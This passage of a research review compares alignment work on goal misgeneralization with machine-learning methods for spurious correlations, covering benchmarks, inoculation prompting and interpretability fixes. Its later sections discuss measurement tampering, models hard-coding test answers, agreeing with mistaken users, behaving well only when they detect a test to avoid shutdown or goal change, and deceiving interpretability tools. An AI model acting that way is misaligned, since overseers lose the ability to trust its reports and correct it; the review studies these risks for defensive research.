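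They also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, with its 240 exceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the worst-group accuracies are followed by their standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Backgrounds, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.1 (10.2) | 84.7 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 33.1 (23.4) | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| ACE, 10% bound | 53.9 (12.8) | 88.9 | 74.0 |
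| DivDis | 67.7 (8.1) | 91.0 | 72.9 |
| ACE, 50% bound | 70.9 (2.3) | 92.8 | 90.7 |

On the bird benchmark, the difference between DivDis and the better version of ACE is within the uncertainty. ACE's clear advantage was that its other head learned to recognize backgrounds. ACE's worst-group accuracy is lower than group DRO's in the studies described earlier, but ACE used no group labels to train or to choose its settings.

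The results also show how much ACE depends on its bound, since 50% is the true mix rate of the Waterbirds test set. To estimate the rate without labels, Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably raise the validation loss. This method gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on realistic photographs. They admit their cutoff for a noticeable rise is ad hoc, and they chose it knowing the test results.

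### Agents and false measurements

In an earlier paper, *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the CoinRun agent. They let the agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent trained in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

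ACE collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for a simple program that kept moving right. The standard agent had no extra practice in the new levels, so the comparison is not quite fair. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although the paper is subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation".

Measurement tampering is closer to what alignment researchers expect from advanced AI. An AI system may learn to make its sensors show success when it has failed. In trusted training data the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" are perfectly correlated. The correlation fails only in untrusted data, where the measurements sometimes look good even though the outcome is bad.

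Daniels and colleagues used ACE on two existing benchmarks to detect measurements that falsely indicated a good outcome. They needed only one pattern of disagreement, good measurements with a bad outcome, because the system in these benchmarks never tampers when the outcome is good. On one benchmark, ACE came within 0.01 of the best method, which scored 0.985 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On the other, it beat the simple baselines but not the best method, which scored 0.961.

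That method looks for cases where several measurements contradict each other. ACE did not use such contradictions, so it might still work against a system that falsifies every measurement.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Language models allow another approach, because a developer can describe a proxy to them in words. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on restaurant reviews with ratings from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. Each review came with a list of its topics, which made the correlation easy to learn. They reversed the correlation in the test set.

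The model can't predict the rating from a mention of ambiance alone, because it still has to tell a 3 from a 4. But the training reviews include no restaurant with good ambiance that got a 1.

Their remedy is to add a sentence to every training prompt telling the model that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others, then remove it at test time. The best of six wordings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and even the worst did substantially better than training normally and telling the model at test time that any review can have any rating. Sentences about the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the benefit does not come just from changing the prompt.

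Wichers and colleagues give a simple model of why this works. Training raises a behaviour only until it reaches the level that the training data reward. If the prompt already produces most of that behaviour, training has less to add:

change after training = k · (level rewarded − level produced by the prompt)

The constant k describes how much of the change from training remains when the added sentence is removed. Suppose an untrained model relies on ambiance at a level of 10 out of 100, the data reward a level of 90, and the added sentence alone raises the model to 70. Ordinary training raises that level from 10 to 90. Training with the sentence raises it only from 70 to 90, a change of 20, so if k = 1 the model ends at 10 + 20 = 30 without the sentence.

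In a separate test with several writing styles, k was usually close to 1. On the reviews, wordings that made the untrained model rely more on ambiance also protected it better (correlation 0.90). A developer could therefore compare wordings before training.

The same reasoning predicts a side effect, which appeared when the researchers wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness. Asking for playful answers during training kept the model from learning either, because playful answers also tended to be empathetic and the prompt left little empathy for training to add. A developer could likewise lose part of a core feature if describing the proxy also brings out the core feature.

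Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested the same idea at about the same time in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole.

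Like group DRO, inoculation requires a developer to know the proxy in advance, but it does not require exceptions in the training data. A general description of the proxy can be enough. For example, Tan and colleagues used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to reduce broad misbehaviour in models trained on three narrow datasets.

Small changes in the wording of a training prompt can matter. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on conversations where users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems. Because the users in the training data were always right, the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the sentence much less effective.

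The inoculated review model can also still use the proxy when asked. When the researchers told it to favour ambiance, it did so more than a model trained without inoculation.

### Consistency training on the same reviews

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used a version of the restaurant reviews to test methods that train a model to agree with itself. Developers like these methods because they need few human labels. Africa and Mani gave each language model one of four faults, including reliance on ambiance and agreement with mistaken users, and then applied seven consistency methods.

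On the reviews, five methods that train a model on its own answers had no systematic effect on its reliance on the proxy. Reliance fell in half of 173 runs, and the average change for each method was under four points. Agreement with mistaken users usually increased, and fell in only 25% of 174 runs.

Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to suppress unstable faults and can strengthen stable ones. Using a review's mention of ambiance as a proxy is not clearly either kind of fault. But the mention is there however the model formats its answer, so the model can give perfectly consistent answers while relying on the proxy.

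The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Training the model to give the same answer to both reduced the fault by 13.2 points on average, with improvement in 14 of 20 runs. Training it to have the same internal activations on both increased the fault by 9.5 points, with improvement in 6 of 20 runs. Neither result was statistically significant, so the reviews give little reason to expect consistency training to remove a proxy.

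### Removing a proxy from inside the network

Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal activations represent, use planted correlations to check whether their explanations are useful. If they have correctly identified the part of a network that represents a proxy, removing that part should make the network rely on the core feature.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the correct answer as well as occupation did. The researchers decomposed the activations into features that people can often interpret, and estimated which features affected the classifier's answers. A person then judged which of these features concerned gender, and the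 researchers switched those off.

On biographies with all four combinations of gender and occupation, the edited classifier predicted occupation much better, and its answers matched gender only slightly more often than chance. The method needed no biographies of female professors or male nurses to find the proxy. The person who judged the features supplied the information about which one was intended, much as the extra labels do in DivDis.

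Concept ablation fine-tuning makes a similar change during training. In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) find directions in a model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. For a unit vector v along such a direction, they replace each activation h with h − (h · v)v, which removes the part of h along v. The model then has to fit the training data without that concept. This can work only if the directions capture the proxy and little of the core feature.

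### Asking for help

An agent that notices an unfamiliar situation could ask a person what to do instead of following its proxy. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues tested this with the CoinRun agent in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), comparing several rules for when to ask a supervisor for help. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance.

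But when the rules for asking for help relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked too late, after it had already made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this state did not represent the coin. A new last layer could correct the Waterbirds networks, but it can't correct an agent that has never learned to represent the coin, because there is no coin feature to reweight. Such an agent's internal state also doesn't indicate when the coin has moved.

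## What have alignment researchers left aside, and has it mattered?

Some alignment researchers have adapted methods from the work on spurious correlations, but others who write about proxies have made little use of it, as their reference lists and experiments show. These omissions probably made little difference to the demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, but they matter more when a paper proposes a remedy.

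### What the papers cite

The table covers four papers: the goal misgeneralization studies by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, the inoculation study by Wichers and colleagues, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024). The last is a position paper on how training could give advanced AI unintended goals.

| Work | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
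|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| WILDS | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| DomainBed | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Last-layer retraining | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Invariant risk minimization | Cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Survey of shortcut learning | Cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
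| Underspecification | Cited | Cited | Not cited | Not cited |

The CoinRun paper could hardly have cited last-layer retraining, which appeared in the same year, but the other works were already available. Other alignment writing overlaps more with this literature. The survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues discusses distributionally robust optimization. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) calls for benchmarks with unusual and extreme shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, though it does not cite DomainBed.

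Citations are weak evidence of what alignment researchers have used from this work. Langosco and colleagues cite invariant risk minimization and suggest it might help, but they never train an agent with it. Their remedy for CoinRun is to place some coins at random, which adds exceptions to the correlation, but they cite no work on balancing. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several functions that fit the training data and asking a person when the functions disagree. They do not cite DivDis, which works in much the same way.

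### Tuning and rebalancing

A method can look better than it is when researchers choose its settings using data that reveal the intended feature, as the results for JTT showed. Langosco and colleagues largely avoid this problem. Their agents never saw the test environment in training, except when the researchers added randomly placed coins to the training levels, and the paper lists a single set of training settings. Shah and colleagues chose the final parameters for their own CoinRun agents by average reward during training.

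This is a sensible way to demonstrate a failure, but it doesn't show how much the failure depends on the training settings. When the Waterbirds training data has no exceptions to the correlation, published worst-group accuracies for ERM range from 7% to 38%, so training choices may matter even when the data cannot distinguish the two features. Researchers could have tried many settings and scored the resulting agents on some levels where the coin had been moved, which could have shown whether some ordinary agents learn to pursue the coin.

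Wichers and colleagues did use revealing data. They measured how strongly a candidate sentence makes the untrained model rely on ambiance as

reliance = accuracy on reviews with the training correlation − accuracy on reviews with the correlation reversed

A developer who already has reversed reviews could simply add them to the training data, and a developer without them would probably get a somewhat worse result than the best one reported. But the choice of sentence cannot explain the whole benefit, since even the worst of the six sentences did substantially better than correcting the model only at test time.

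Simple rebalancing needs training examples that break the spurious correlation, so it could not have helped the main CoinRun agent, which never saw a coin outside its usual place. It was possible in the version that placed the coin randomly in 2% of levels, where sampling both kinds of level equally would have used those levels 25 times as often. Langosco and colleagues instead raised the share of levels with randomly placed coins. That avoids repeating the same few levels, but a developer with a fixed dataset may not be able to do it.

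One of Shah and colleagues' games would have been better for testing rebalancing. An agent on a small grid gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. During training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples.

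Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem. Yet even the short episodes contained evidence against the proxy, because the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. Giving more weight to any moments without monsters might also have worked. Trying this would have shown whether the agent needed new situations or only more emphasis on rare ones.

The same question arises in a coding experiment by Wichers and colleagues, who trained a model on solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one test shown with each problem. When half of the training solutions were honest instead, every inoculating sentence they tried left the model better at solving problems than before training. They also trained a reference model on honest solutions only, which is what perfect filtering would achieve. They did not test an imperfect filter or extra weight on solutions that seem honest, which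 are the more realistic alternatives for a developer who cannot identify every cheat.

### Several proxies and the worst case

Li and colleagues' work on image classifiers suggests testing several proxies together, because removing one can make a model rely more on another. In CoinRun, the right-hand side of the level and the wall at its end both predict where the coin is. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by letting the agent pass through the wall, but they did this only to find out what it had learned. Their remedy breaks both correlations at once, so it doesn't show whether an agent that stops using one proxy would switch to the other.

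In the arithmetic experiment by Wichers and colleagues, the training answers both praised the user and agreed with the user's solution, which was always correct. Including sentences that asked for praise during training made the finished model praise users less. But with most of these sentences, the model agreed with wrong solutions at least as often as after ordinary training, so a developer who measured only praise would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

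The alignment papers are better at reporting the worst case than one might expect from their reference lists. Shah and colleagues score their sphere-visiting agent separately with each kind of partner, and report Gopher's needless questions separately for expressions with zero, one, two and three unknowns. This is much like reporting accuracy for each group. Gopher handled the other cases well, so an average would have partly hidden its failure on expressions with no unknowns.

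The researchers say less about how training runs differ. In the monster game, they trained ten agents for each episode length and discarded the best and the worst before averaging. D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification gives a reason to examine those two in particular, because agents that do equally well in training can behave differently afterward. The discarded runs probably would not have changed the main comparison, but they might have shown that some agents trained on short episodes learned the intended goal.

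For the restaurant reviews, Wichers and colleagues average accuracy over the five ratings. An appendix separates reviews that mention ambiance from those that do not, but the paper does not report accuracy for the worst combination of rating and topic. An average of 60% could mean 80% on one half of the reviews and 40% on the other. The missing figure could therefore change how complete the remedy looks, but not whether it helps on average.

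### The case against adopting machine-learning terms

Leaving this literature aside may also have had advantages. Richard Ngo, the first author of the 2024 position paper, argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that alignment researchers paid too much attention to machine learning's ontology, the basic concepts the field uses to describe its subject. The main goal of the 2024 paper was in some sense to make alignment ideas understandable to machine learning researchers, and Ngo now considers the paper much less valuable than he once did.

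The argument starts with language models. Machine learning researchers used to assume that developers set an agent's goal through its reward function. Their concepts had no place for giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language, or for "situational awareness", a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. Both ideas are now in general use, which Ngo takes as a sign that the alignment concepts described these systems better. Before that, translating alignment concepts into machine learning terms was slow and sometimes confused the alignment researchers themselves.

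One of Ngo's examples is the term "goal misgeneralization", which implies that there is a correct way to generalize and the agent misses it. Ngo thinks the problem is that correct generalization isn't well defined. The maze with a yellow gem and a red line is a simple case, since neither choice is correct until the designer says which feature matters. For an AI trained to be helpful, people may have no settled answer about what it should do in situations nobody has considered, so they couldn't label a test set of those situations.

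This objection has little force against CoinRun, where the reward still defines success after the coin moves. It is stronger for broad goals such as helpfulness. But researchers studying spurious correlations had run into the same difficulty when they tried to say which features count as spurious. Following that work more closely would have led alignment researchers toward Ngo's point.

Ngo and colleagues give a better reason for keeping some of the concepts separate. Suppose an agent plans by using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Improving the first model makes the agent more competent, but if the second is biased, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Methods that usually improve generalization could therefore make goal misgeneralization worse, and a single robustness score would not reveal it.

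Ngo does acknowledge that machine learning researchers push alignment researchers to be more precise and to build on existing work. Replies to his post are divided and mostly concern other concepts. One agrees with him about weak-to-strong generalization, an OpenAI project in which weaker models supervised stronger ones. As the commenter remembers it, the project framed alignment in machine-learning terms so that more researchers could contribute, and this didn't work out.

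Other commenters disagree about the alternatives Ngo favours, especially describing models by the personas they adopt. One calls that work unfalsifiable and considers ordinary safety research at AI companies more useful, while another thinks the persona idea has helped guide experiments on how fine-tuned models generalize. A third argues that researchers cannot wait to settle what "alignment" or "honesty" means before running experiments. Waterbirds supports this last point, since researchers learned a good deal from it without agreeing on a definition of "spurious".

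### The case for integration

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk excludes researchers with other motives and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt such risks. Their review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found a great deal of practical work on the safety of current systems. Of the eight types of risk they identified, noise and outliers were the most common subject, and changing data distributions were the second least common, after undesirable behaviour.

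They argue that this work extends established safety engineering and that the field should include all of it. However, "robust" was one of their search terms, so they were likely to find work on robustness, although each paper also had to state a need for safe AI. The review also leaves out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the early discussion of goal misgeneralization took place. The review shows that alignment research has plenty of work to connect with, but not how much it would gain from doing so.

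Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, make a more technical case. They look for problems in the two fields whose formal definitions match, so that methods for one can be adapted to the other. One method for distribution shift multiplies each training example's loss by

weight = probability of the example in the new data / probability of the example in the training data

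On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images and 11.1% of the test images, so each such training image would get a weight of about 9.5. Liu, Tang and colleagues show that data pruning, which looks for a small training set that works nearly as well as the full one, has the same structure, where the selected images correspond to the training data and the full set corresponds to the new data.

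This correspondence is real, but they say it benefits safety because researchers with little computing power could study large models. Their survey focuses on this kind of access and on security, fairness and trustworthiness, none of which is specifically about a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal. The survey therefore supports integration in general more than it supports using group DRO for alignment.

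In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a more direct link between the two fields. They wanted robustness research to go beyond classification and study "competent errors", such as an assistant that can book a flight but chooses the wrong destination. ACE is an example of work that links the fields, applying a method for ambiguous image datasets to the CoinRun agent.

### What group-robust training could not have supplied

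Group DRO protects a model against new mixtures of known groups, so someone has to name the groups in advance. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that learned to schedule social events before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its user tended to meet friends in restaurants, so it keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic, when the user would prefer a video call. None of its training examples come from a pandemic, and few developers would have thought to label examples by whether there was one. Twenty yes-or-no conditions of this kind would define more than a million groups, and most would have no examples.

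An agent's own actions can also create situations that were rare or absent earlier in training. In another game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, on a grid with room for ten trees. When n trees are standing, the chance that a new one grows is

r = max( 0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11) )

The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. Early in training, the agent rarely managed to chop a tree, so chopping faster earned it more reward. Once it was good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole grid and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. Treating "few trees left" as a group would have required examples that the agent seldom produced while it was still bad at chopping.

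Group-robust training also cannot correct a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Shah and colleagues compare an AI that does its task as intended with one that has another goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both behave identically in training, so they have the same loss in every group. Their worst-group loss, average loss and any reweighted loss are therefore also equal, and none of these objectives favors the intended model.

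Adding a group for ordinary use would not solve this, because the developer would have to collect and score examples for that group, and the model might recognize that it was being scored. Ngo and colleagues argue that such a model would aim for high reward in training because its supervisors would then be more likely to trust and deploy it, and because training would be less likely to change its goals.

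The direct evidence in these papers is limited. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether news articles could have been part of its pretraining data, and it classified all of them correctly. When the researchers removed explicit dates, it still used other clues in the text. The experiment did not show that GPT-4 could recognize a test, or that it would behave differently if it did. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an older example in which simple digital organisms evolved to detect when they were being monitored and "play dead" until the monitoring ended.

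For such cases, Shah and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal computation as well as its outputs. A model that deliberately hides its goal must in some sense represent that its developers would object, and interpretability tools might detect this. Last-layer retraining is a modest precedent because it uncovered knowledge of birds that networks had learned but were not using. But training gave those networks no incentive to hide what they represented, and Shah and colleagues warn that training against interpretability tools could produce a model that deceives the tools as well.
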